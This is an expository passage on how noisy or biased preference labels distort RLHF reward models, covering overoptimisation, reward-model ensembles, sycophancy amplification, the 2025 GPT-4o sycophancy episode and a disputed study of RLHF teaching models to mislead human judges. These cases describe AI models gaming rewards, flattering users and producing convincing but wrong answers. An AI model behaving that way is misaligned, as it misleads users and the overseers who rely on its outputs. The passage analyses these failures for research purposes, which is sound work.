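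Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained a text generator on a flawed reward because of a programming error rather than bad labels. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually have led to incoherent text. But it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy sought negative sentiment while still writing natural language. Labellers had given explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller who notices something wrong halt training.

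As in the wedding case, the policy converged on one kind of text for every prompt. Explicit text scored lowest under the labellers' rule, so the reversal made it score highest. Fluency comes mainly from the original model and the KL penalty, so the fluent writing was not evidence that the reward was sound.

### Steering one token at a time

In Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), Deng and Raffel's method described earlier, the reward model learns to score unfinished text by training on reviews that have only one label each. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) show in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* that if several reviews share an opening, the loss is lowest when the opening's score is a weighted average of their labels.

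The token weights in RAD's loss can bias the scores of neutral openings. The loss gives later tokens more weight, then divides by a total that depends on the review's length. In a 20-token review, a three-token opening has a weight of 3/210, but in a 60-token review it has only 3/1,830. Suppose "We bought this" begins equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the positive ones have 20 tokens and the negative ones 60. The weighted average label is then 0.90 instead of 0.50, even though every label is correct and the opening expresses no sentiment. If buyers write longer reviews when they complain, RAD's scores for shared openings would lean towards positive. Neither paper tests for this.

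Most longer openings appear only once in the data, so the model has little evidence about how context changes a word's effect. Troshin and colleagues treat the rewards as a table with a row for each opening and a column for each possible next token. If each row has only one known entry, multiplying one number for the opening by one number for the token can fit every known entry. The real data needs more than that, but they estimate that a sum of fewer than 256 such products can fit it with a small error, even though the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

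A reward model that largely ignores context might give "great" a high reward wherever it appears. In an example published by Deng and Raffel, RAD is steering towards positive sentiment and continues the prompt "Meanwhile the iron and lead" with "industries, which provide a great deal of economic and social support". Here "great" expresses quantity, though the sentence is still mildly favourable. A single example can't show why RAD produced the phrase, but it illustrates how a word with a high reward can fit into flat prose.

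Troshin and colleagues also built a faster version that scores all the candidate tokens in one pass. It controlled sentiment slightly better than the original reward model when trained to copy that model's scores, but slightly worse when trained directly on the review labels. They suspect that copying helps because the original model has already averaged the conflicting labels for short openings. This averaging would reduce random noise, but the copy would still learn any consistent bias.

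To protect neutral words, their version adds a penalty during training that pushes the effect of randomly chosen tokens towards zero. The reward then tends to change the language model's choices only when the labels support a change. In an experiment on toxic language, the penalty made the text more fluent.

### Judging the output with a related classifier

To test RAD, Deng and Raffel used it to steer GPT-2 Large on 10,000 prompts, with 25 continuations for each. They measured success by the share of continuations that a classifier called positive. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds the text less predictable and usually means that the writing is less fluent. These are the results when RAD chose among the 50 most probable tokens:

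| Steering strength β | Positive, negative prompts | Positive, neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 50% | 11.4 |
| 10 | 22% | 87% | 18.0 |
| 30 | 52% | 95% | 25.0 |
| 60 | 64% | 97% | 39.2 |

A DistilBERT classifier fine-tuned on SST-2 scored RAD's outputs. The same kind of classifier had rated a film positive or negative depending on whether it was shot in France or Afghanistan. RAD's reward model was trained on Amazon Polarity and then on SST-2, so the two models learned partly from the same labels. If both learned the same spurious feature, RAD will steer text towards it and the classifier will score the result as a success.

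The results suggest that RAD's text is unusually easy for the judge to classify. This type of classifier is right on about 91% of SST-2's development sentences. If it made mistakes at random at that rate, it would label only about 91% of continuations positive even if all of them were. It labeled 97% of RAD's continuations positive. They may simply be more clearly positive than typical film-review sentences, or they may contain cues that the reward model and the judge both weight too heavily. Human ratings could distinguish between these explanations, but Deng and Raffel collected none.

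The judge also has no neutral class, so it counts a neutral sentence as either a success or a failure. Without steering, GPT-2 scored 0.00% on negative prompts and 50.02% on neutral ones. Scores this close to 0% and 50% suggest that the prompts were sorted by how a similar classifier scored GPT-2's own continuations. A "neutral" prompt may therefore be one whose continuations get an even mix of positive and negative labels, rather than one that leads to neutral text.

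Deng and Raffel point out that two of the methods in the comparison, PPO and Quark, used the judging classifier itself during training. On neutral prompts, PPO and Quark scored 94% and 95% with perplexities of about 15, while RAD had a perplexity of 25 at a similar score. Some of their advantage may come from training on the judge's scores. Troshin and colleagues used the same type of judge, so the slight improvement they found from copying has the same weakness.

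When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, they used the same sentiment classifier to label the training preferences and to evaluate the results. They took the first two to eight tokens of 25,000 IMDb reviews and had a fine-tuned GPT-2 write four continuations of each, which gave six pairs per review and 150,000 pairs in total. In each pair, the continuation that the classifier rated more likely to be positive became the preferred one. After training, the classifier scored the policies' writing, and these scores served as the "ground-truth" reward.

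DPO achieved a higher reward than the other methods at every level of KL divergence, including versions of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's score. The test was meant to show whether DPO maximises a known reward efficiently, and this is good evidence that it does. It is weaker evidence for the abstract's statement that DPO controls sentiment better than PPO, because nobody read the generated reviews to check their sentiment. The researchers had already replaced the default classifier and language model after finding the default rewards "somewhat inaccurate" and the text poor. The choice of classifier evidently mattered, but the test treated the new classifier's scores as correct, including its remaining errors.

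The test also leaves out label noise. The classifier always labels the continuation with the higher probability as better, so it treats a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50 the same way as one scored 0.99 and 0.01. Human labellers would disagree about the first pair and sometimes make mistakes on the second. The results therefore don't show which method would work best with human labels.

Ziegler and colleagues' comparison shows why such tests need human readers. The policy that people liked less would have looked like a success if it had been evaluated only with the review classifier.

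### The same problem with toxic language

Early classifiers for toxic language had a similar problem. They often gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mentioned minorities, such as "I am a gay man". Words for these groups often appeared in insults in the training comments, so the words became a spurious feature. In 2019, Google's Jigsaw unit released a dataset for a competition to reduce what it called unintended bias in toxicity classification.

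Deng and Raffel trained RAD's toxicity reward on 2 million comments from that dataset. Its labels are numbers between 0 and 1, so borderline comments don't have to be put into one of two classes. Deng and Raffel then scored RAD's output with Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that Jigsaw also makes. With β = 100, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic fell from 26% to 0.4%.

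If the reward model still gives higher toxicity scores to mentions of a minority, steering will remove some harmless text along with the abuse. Suppose a harmless word raises the predicted toxicity of a sentence by 0.1. RAD makes that word about 7 times less likely at β = 20 and about 22,000 times less likely at β = 100. If Perspective API has the same bias, measured toxicity falls when the generator stops mentioning the group. Deng and Raffel's other measures, fluency and diversity of wording, would hardly change. Troshin and colleagues acknowledge that reducing measured toxicity could introduce other harms.

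### Summaries that lose their emotion

A reward not designed to measure sentiment can also change a text's tone. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained Llama and Mistral models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They report that RLHF made the summaries more neutral, reducing the variance in their sentiment by 30–40%. In a small check, three people rated the expressiveness of 50 pairs of summaries, giving the RLHF versions an average of 2.1, against 3.4 for the others. DPO had a similar but weaker effect.

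Krasitskii and colleagues blame mainly the KL penalty, but their own numbers are hard to reconcile with this explanation.

| Training | β | Variance in sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 |

The variance falls by 65% at the highest β. It should instead move back towards 0.210 as β rises, because a stronger KL penalty should keep the policy closer to the original model. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which could come from an error in the training code or from something else that changed between runs.

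The researchers also traced the training signal on emotional words to its sources. The influence was 82% negative for the KL penalty, 75% for a part of PPO that limits the size of each update, and 58% for the reward model. They write that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence, but in their table that figure is the negative share of the penalty's own influence, not its share of the negative influence from all sources. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) also names the KL penalty as a primary cause of the suppression, and both papers propose relaxing it for emotional words. Krasitskii and colleagues found that this restored some of the lost variance.

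They also suggest that neutral wording is a safe choice when annotators disagree, but under the Bradley–Terry loss, disagreement alone would not make it safer. If half the annotators prefer a summary with the word "heartbreaking" and half prefer a plain one, the learned margin between the two is 0, and training does not push the policy to avoid the word. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it does not penalise a text for dividing opinion.

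Plain wording would gain an advantage if undecided annotators tended to choose it. Suppose half the annotators have preferences and split evenly, while the other half have none and always pick the plain summary because it seems less risky. The plain summary then wins 75% of comparisons, and its learned reward is 1.10 higher. At β = 0.1, this multiplies its odds by about 59,000. Krasitskii and colleagues did not vary the preference labels, so it is unknown whether such forced choices contributed to the flat summaries.

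## Optimising against rewards learned from noisy comparisons

A reward model overrates some texts and underrates others. If a developer accepts whatever the language model writes first, the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. They stop cancelling out under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning because these methods favour texts with high scores, including overrated ones.

Suppose the true quality of a model's texts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each learned score is the true quality plus an independent error of the same typical size. On average, the best-scoring of 64 texts then has a score of 3.31 but a quality of 1.66, so half of the apparent gain is error. This proportion stays the same however many texts the developer samples.

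True quality at least keeps rising in that example, but it can fall if the reward model makes rare, large mistakes. Suppose the scores are correct for nearly every text, but one text in 1,000 has some feature that earns it a score of 6 although its true quality is −3.

| Texts sampled | Chance of drawing an overrated text | Average score of the pick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.05 | 1.01 |
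| 64 | 6% | 2.57 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.99 | −0.71 |
| 12,500 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | −3.00 |

Only about 0.2% of random test pairs would contain an overrated text, so an accuracy test would barely detect the problem. When true quality rises and then falls during optimisation, researchers call it overoptimisation. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, considers it unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

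A KL penalty limits the problem but doesn't remove it. If the learned reward is the true reward plus an error e, the optimal-policy formula gives

π(learned reward) ∝ π(true reward) · exp(e/β).

The policy is therefore the one the true reward would have produced, reweighted towards overrated texts, meaning those with positive errors. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this extra weighting to show that the loss of true reward grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. In practice the loss must level off once the policy produces little except overrated texts.

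### Ensembles trained on flipped labels

If reward models make different mistakes, several of them together should be harder to exploit than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with and without wrong labels. They took their design from an earlier study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people by labelling the training pairs and later judging the results.

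The gold model had 7 billion parameters and had learned from human preferences. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. One dataset kept these labels, while in another 25% of them were reversed to imitate the rate at which people disagree. The reward models trained on this data were much smaller than the gold model, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on identical data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

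Coste and colleagues combined the members' scores r₁ to r_k in three ways:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × (variance of r₁, …, r_k)

Here λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a text. The scores below are invented, with λ = 0.5.

| Text | True quality | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
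|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 5.9 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

A single faulty score is enough to lift text A above text B under the mean, but not under the other two rules.

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter were wrong. With noisy labels, plain averaging still led to overoptimisation, while the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed none. Overoptimisation also began sooner with noisy labels. With correct labels, they found it hard to observe at all within their sampling limit.

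These percentages are difficult to interpret because pairwise rewards have no fixed zero, so win rates are clearer. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' picks higher than those of single reward models about 58% of the time. The rule for combining rewards made little difference, with win rates of 57.8% for the mean and 58.3% for the worst case, even though the mean had passed its peak by then. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, win rates were higher, at 72% for the mean and 74% for the uncertainty-weighted rule.

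The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) prevented overoptimisation with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Plain averaging worked best at β = 0.1. With the smallest reward models, averaging won only 51% of comparisons against single models, while the cautious rules won 58% and 59%.

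The variance of the members' scores suggests why. It started much higher with noisy labels, and during PPO training it grew about 2.5-fold under plain averaging but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the plain average had moved towards texts on which the reward models disagreed, where one member's mistake can produce a high average.

Ordinary validation would not have identified the reward models that were vulnerable to overoptimisation. In one group of five models trained on correct labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

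### Errors that every member shares

All three rules rank text C first in the table above, although it is the worst of the three texts, because every reward model overrates it. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of the average error is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5. Penalising disagreement doesn't help with the shared part either, because that part is the same in every member.

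Ensemble members trained on the same labels will share the errors those labels cause. In the earlier example, the reward model learned from hurried judges' labels to add 0.32 for length. Five networks trained on those labels would all learn about the same bonus, so averaging would not remove it. Giving each network a different part of the dataset would not help, because every part would reflect the judges' habit.

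Coste and colleagues' experiment tested ensembles under favourable conditions, because it reversed labels without regard to content and so gave the reward models no consistent bias to learn. The five ensemble members can still share some chance patterns, since they were trained on the same reversed labels.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a general version of this result. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average reward approaches the policy that the members' expected reward would produce. The remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so halving it takes four times as many. The ensemble removes the harm if the expected reward equals the true one, but if the expected reward is biased, the policy approaches one trained on that biased reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same limit for AI judges, where correlated judges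 provide less information than their number of votes suggests.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors in reward models trained on real human preferences. To make ensembles of reward models more diverse, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. They used the largest of these reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts, and a judging model compared the selections with the original policy's summaries. The selections won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one language model, and 90% with an ensemble built on five.

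Training with reinforcement learning still exposed weaknesses shared by all the ensemble members. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, which made it easy to avoid contradicting the source.

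The lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so wrong labels are not an obvious cause of them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same way once the policy moves far from the training data, so their agreement there is not evidence that they are right. A judge trained on the same preference data detected less overoptimisation than PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen that data.

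The worst-case rule can also fail because the rewards have no fixed zero. One ensemble member might score every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others. The minimum would then always come from that member, and the ensemble would reduce to a single model. To keep the members' zero points close, Eisenstein and colleagues added to the training loss a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two rewards.

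Ensembles also take a lot of compute to train and run. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced this in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* by attaching three scoring layers to one shared network and taking the lowest score. This worked about as well as three separate reward models, but they did not test it with flipped labels. Any mistake in the shared network's features could affect all three scores.

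### A scaling law with a third of the labels flipped

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the September 2026 study described earlier, seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, since rewards followed the same trend with 33.6% of labels flipped. The researchers, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, propose that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend. Raising K helps until it reaches about log M. After that, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%.

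To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192. For the two smaller sizes, the predicted curve explained about 99% of the variation in these peaks with correct labels and 95–96% with noisy ones. A curve based on log M without the square root fitted the smallest model's noisy results equally well.

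A good fit is weak evidence about how much the noise reduced the reward. Aouad and colleagues fitted each curve's height and slope separately, so noisy labels could lower every peak and the peaks would still follow a curve of the same form. Their theorem allows for this, because the gain it guarantees includes a constant that depends on the amount of noise. The peaks also don't show how far reward falls after them. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best n, but a developer who has only the noisy reward cannot tell where to stop increasing n.

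The two studies also used different noise. Aouad and colleagues' Bradley–Terry labels were wrong mainly on close pairs. The overall flip rate matches that of a pair whose rewards differ by 0.68, so many of the pairs must have been close. Coste and colleagues' flips also fell on clear pairs, where mistakes distort the learned margins more. Neither study included errors that favour a particular kind of answer.

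### From biased labels to sycophantic replies

Sycophancy is a well-known result of errors that favour one kind of answer. A sycophantic model endorses the user's beliefs even when they are false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced how a bias in comparisons could become a much larger bias in a policy's replies.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model endorses it in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. When annotators compare an endorsement with a correction, they prefer the endorsement 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss turns this into a reward bonus of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for endorsing. If the replies don't differ in any other way, the optimal policy behaves as follows:

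| KL penalty | Replies that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20% |
| β = 1 | 27% |
| β = 0.5 | 36% |
| β = 0.2 | 65% |
| β = 0.1 | 94% |

Annotators who are nearly evenly divided can therefore produce a policy that almost always agrees with the user.

Shapira and colleagues proved that the change in how often a behaviour occurs equals its covariance with exp(r/β) across the original model's replies, divided by the average of exp(r/β). If the original model almost never endorses the belief, the covariance is close to zero, so optimisation changes the frequency of endorsement very little. Best-of-n follows a similar formula, with a power of each reply's rank in place of the exponential.

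Weak optimisation against the reward increases sycophancy if endorsements have a higher average reward than corrections. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference in average reward depends on the average log-odds of the endorsement winning across mixed pairs, not on which side wins more often. For example, suppose there are ten equally common types of pair, and endorsements win 60% of the time in nine of them but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is especially persuasive. The average log-odds is then (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so corrections have a slightly higher average reward even though endorsements win most comparisons. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few endorsements with very high rewards could still make sycophancy rise.

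Whether the annotators' choices are label noise depends on why they made them. An annotator who knows that the belief is false but values a supportive tone is recording a real preference. One who would have chosen the correction after checking the facts has produced a wrong label. One-sided mistakes of this kind can create the bonus, whereas symmetric flips would only shrink it. If careful judges preferred the correction 60% of the time and 30% of those choices flipped, the endorsement would win 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of the recorded comparisons.

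To see whether existing rewards have this bias, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

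The experiment supports the claim that optimisation amplifies whatever bias the reward has. It doesn't show that the bias comes from the labels, because the researchers scored existing reward models without varying their training data. Replies written under instructions to agree or to correct may also differ in length or tone, which could affect their scores. On most prompts, the truthful reply scored higher.

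Shapira and colleagues also calculated the smallest deduction for endorsing false beliefs that would stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. In the example above, this deduction is 0.41, which exactly cancels the bonus. Applying the deduction requires a detector that recognises when a response endorses a false belief, and a policy could learn to exploit that detector's errors too.

They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but chatbot users do rate replies to their own prompts.

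### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

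Adding a new reward can reverse a preference even when the old reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply 1.0 above a flattering one, while a new user-rating reward scores the flattering reply 1.5 higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the user-rating reward 0.2, the candid reply leads by 0.5, but with equal weights of 0.5, the flattering reply leads by 0.25.

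Most of the thumbs-up ratings probably came from users who did like the reply. The problem was treating their momentary approval as a measure of how good the advice was, so removing accidental clicks would not have fixed it. As with the sentiment reward learned from product reviews, the labels accurately recorded something other than what the developer wanted.

OpenAI's usual checks did not detect the update's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so it shared their bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were positive. At the time, its release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

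OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included updates to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. The case is good evidence that user approval can hide sycophancy from a developer, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward caused the sycophancy.

### Correct labels that depend on missing text

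*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reports that RLHF made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right but did not make the answers more accurate. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Other researchers who reran the code dispute how much the result shows about ordinary RLHF.

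They found that training had cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could read about 4,000. For most questions, the remaining text did not contain the answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. After training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whichever answer was correct.

One of the paper's reward models was trained on labels that marked which answers were correct. A network that isn't given the story can't determine which answer the story supports, so even correct labels are nearly random relative to its input. More or cleaner labels would not supply the missing story. The network can still learn what kind of argument tends to accompany a correct answer, and a policy can imitate that style whether or not its answer is right.

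The critics repeated the experiment with the paper's other reward model, which had learned from general chatbot preferences. They gave it and the policy the full stories, switched to a language model that could read them, and asked for the argument before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, roughly chance.

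When the critics removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell sharply, but the original experiment's pattern of rising reward and declining accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but it can't be the only reason for that pattern. The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges. In the paper's other task, programming, they found that the length limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain those models.

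The original researchers replied that common training software truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source, and they stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. The critics accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading answers, but they object that the paper never mentions these restrictions, and that judges in the earlier research it followed had other help checking an argument when they couldn't read the whole story.

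## Repairing the labels and correcting the loss

Carefully relabelling a whole dataset would be expensive, so most repairs work with the existing noisy labels. Some flip or drop suspect labels. Others keep the labels and change the loss so that wrong ones have less effect on the reward. Either way, the developer has to assume something about what a wrong label looks like.

### A vote of ten reward models

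Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, each in a different order. For every pair, they took each model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and called the average of the ten differences the preference strength. A negative value means that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher, even though they trained on the annotator's choice.

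A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than a response that supplied it. In a conversation about a running routine, the scores of two similar clarifying questions differed by only 0.0027. In a pair about studying for a test, the response labelled as better scored 5.86 lower than the other.

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength. This is close to the 24% error rate that the dataset's 63% agreement rate could imply, but some of these labels may be sincere choices between responses of similar quality. The vote can also miss errors because, unlike in confident learning, the models have trained on the labels they are used to check and may have memorised them.

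To check the vote, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels among the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% among pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. Flipping the labels of the lowest 500 would therefore greatly increase agreement with GPT-4, while flipping those near zero would not. GPT-4 may share biases with the reward models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the labels on the lowest-strength pairs are wrong.

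The researchers then sorted the training pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups, 20% of the data, did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two groups were about 50% accurate, and the other six did much better. Worse-than-chance accuracy is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it seems. The ten earlier models disagreed with these labels because they conflict with the rest of the dataset, so a model trained only on them learns the opposite preferences, whether or not the labels are wrong.

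Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups turned them into useful training data. In the strongest group, training loss quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose, which suggests that the model had learned superficial patterns. Soft labels, which set the target probability somewhat below 1, slowed this overfitting and improved accuracy considerably.

On the full dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with versions that flipped or softened the suspect labels. They also tried an adaptive margin, which requires a larger reward gap when the preference strength is high. The published formula subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so it presumably belongs inside. Ordinary training and the adaptive margin alone scored highest on the original validation labels, but their scores on GPT-4's labels fluctuated. The versions with flipped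 or softened labels were steadier and did better overall. If GPT-4's labels are the better standard, a developer who had only the original labels would have chosen a worse model.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, policies trained on the repaired rewards moved away from the original model at a steady pace, while the other policies drifted suddenly late in training. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 Turbo judged all the modified versions clearly better than ordinary training. The gains on 100 helpfulness prompts were smaller. The researchers suspect that the labels for harmful prompts were noisier, but the adaptive margin alone also helped on those prompts without flipping or softening any label, so removing mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

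### Close calls and minority views

A vote treats a label as suspect if most of the data contradicts it. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives short answers a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. All ten models learn this preference, so every choice of a long answer gets a negative strength. If the developer flips or drops those choices, the remaining labels are unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The repaired dataset no longer shows that anyone disagreed or that the preference was moderate.

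The same thing happens even when no judges hold a minority view. Honest judges sometimes pick the slightly worse of two similar answers, and the reward model learns how close the answers are from how often this happens. Removing those choices makes the gap between the answers look larger than it is.

Systematic errors cause the reverse problem. If hurried annotators favour long answers, all ten reward models can learn that bias from the shared labels. Their vote then matches the hurried annotators' choices and flags labels from careful annotators who chose shorter answers.

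An example of label noise from Pan and colleagues shows how easily a minority view can count as an error. One response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. The researchers call both appropriate but define the practical one as the "true preference", so a label from an annotator who values reassurance more counts as noise. A repair built on that definition will try to remove that annotator's view.

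Models also filter pairs in recent large datasets, as in the experiment from *When Data is the Algorithm* described earlier. For the 40 million pairs of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people verified some of the labels, and language models curated the rest with those labels as a guide. Human checks give the filter information beyond the consensus in the data, but the result still depends on whose judgement the checkers represent.

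Filtering can also make the trained policy worse. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy with DPO, dropped the pairs with the smallest or negative learned margins, and trained again on the rest. They had the language model Claude 3 compare the results with the model before preference training. Filtering raised the win rate from 57.7% to 62.6% for summaries of Reddit posts but lowered it from 59.9% to 55.1% for HH-RLHF dialogues. The dialogue labels may involve more legitimate disagreement, or the filter may have dropped too many difficult but correct pairs, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

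### Labels for neutral text, ties and degrees

A developer who is still collecting labels can avoid some of the noise by giving neutral text its own label. For sentiment, this means adding a third class, which annotators should assign directly, as in DynaSent.

The developer then has to turn three probabilities into one reward, and some formulas exaggerate small differences between neutral sentences. Suppose a classifier gives "The film runs for ninety minutes" a 95% chance of being neutral, 3% of being positive and 2% of being negative. If the reward is the log-odds of positive against negative, this sentence gets log(0.03/0.02) = 0.405, and a sentence with the last two figures swapped gets −0.405. The difference of 0.81 is enough to steer a policy, even though the classifier considers both sentences almost certainly neutral. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives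 rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, which keeps neutral text close to zero.

When comparing two responses, annotators can record a tie or grade how much better one is. Developers often assign each grade a fixed probability, for example 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". Training then pushes the reward margins toward 2.94 and 0.62, whatever the annotators meant by those words.

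*Beyond Binary Preferences*, from March 2026, learns the meaning of each grade from the data. Let s be the reward of response A minus the reward of response B. The model divides the possible values of s into intervals, one for each grade, and assumes

P(grade k) = σ(upper threshold of k − s) − σ(lower threshold of k − s).

The lowest interval starts at −∞ and the highest ends at +∞. With seven grades, from "B much better" to "A much better", there are six thresholds. The tie interval lies around zero, between −ζ and ζ in the symmetric version, so

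P(tie) = σ(ζ − s) − σ(−ζ − s).

If the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, the model expects these labels:

| Label | Equal rewards (s = 0) | A ahead by 2 (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| B better, by any amount | 38% | 8% |
| Tie | 24% | 11% |
| A slightly better | 20% | 20% |
| A better | 13% | 35% |
| A much better | 5% | 27% |

Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together. A tie label pushes s towards zero, as it should when both passages are neutral. In the earlier example, a tie option could therefore have prevented forced choices from creating a margin between wedding and hospital passages.

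On clean labels, the symmetric version of this model had the best average in three of six comparisons on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench, against three simpler ways of using grades and two variants of the same approach. The researchers also report that when it ranked a pair wrongly, the average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Some of that difference is probably due to scale, because their loss penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small, while an ordinary reward model can use any scale.

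To test the model under noise, they replaced a share of the training labels with grades drawn at random:

| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

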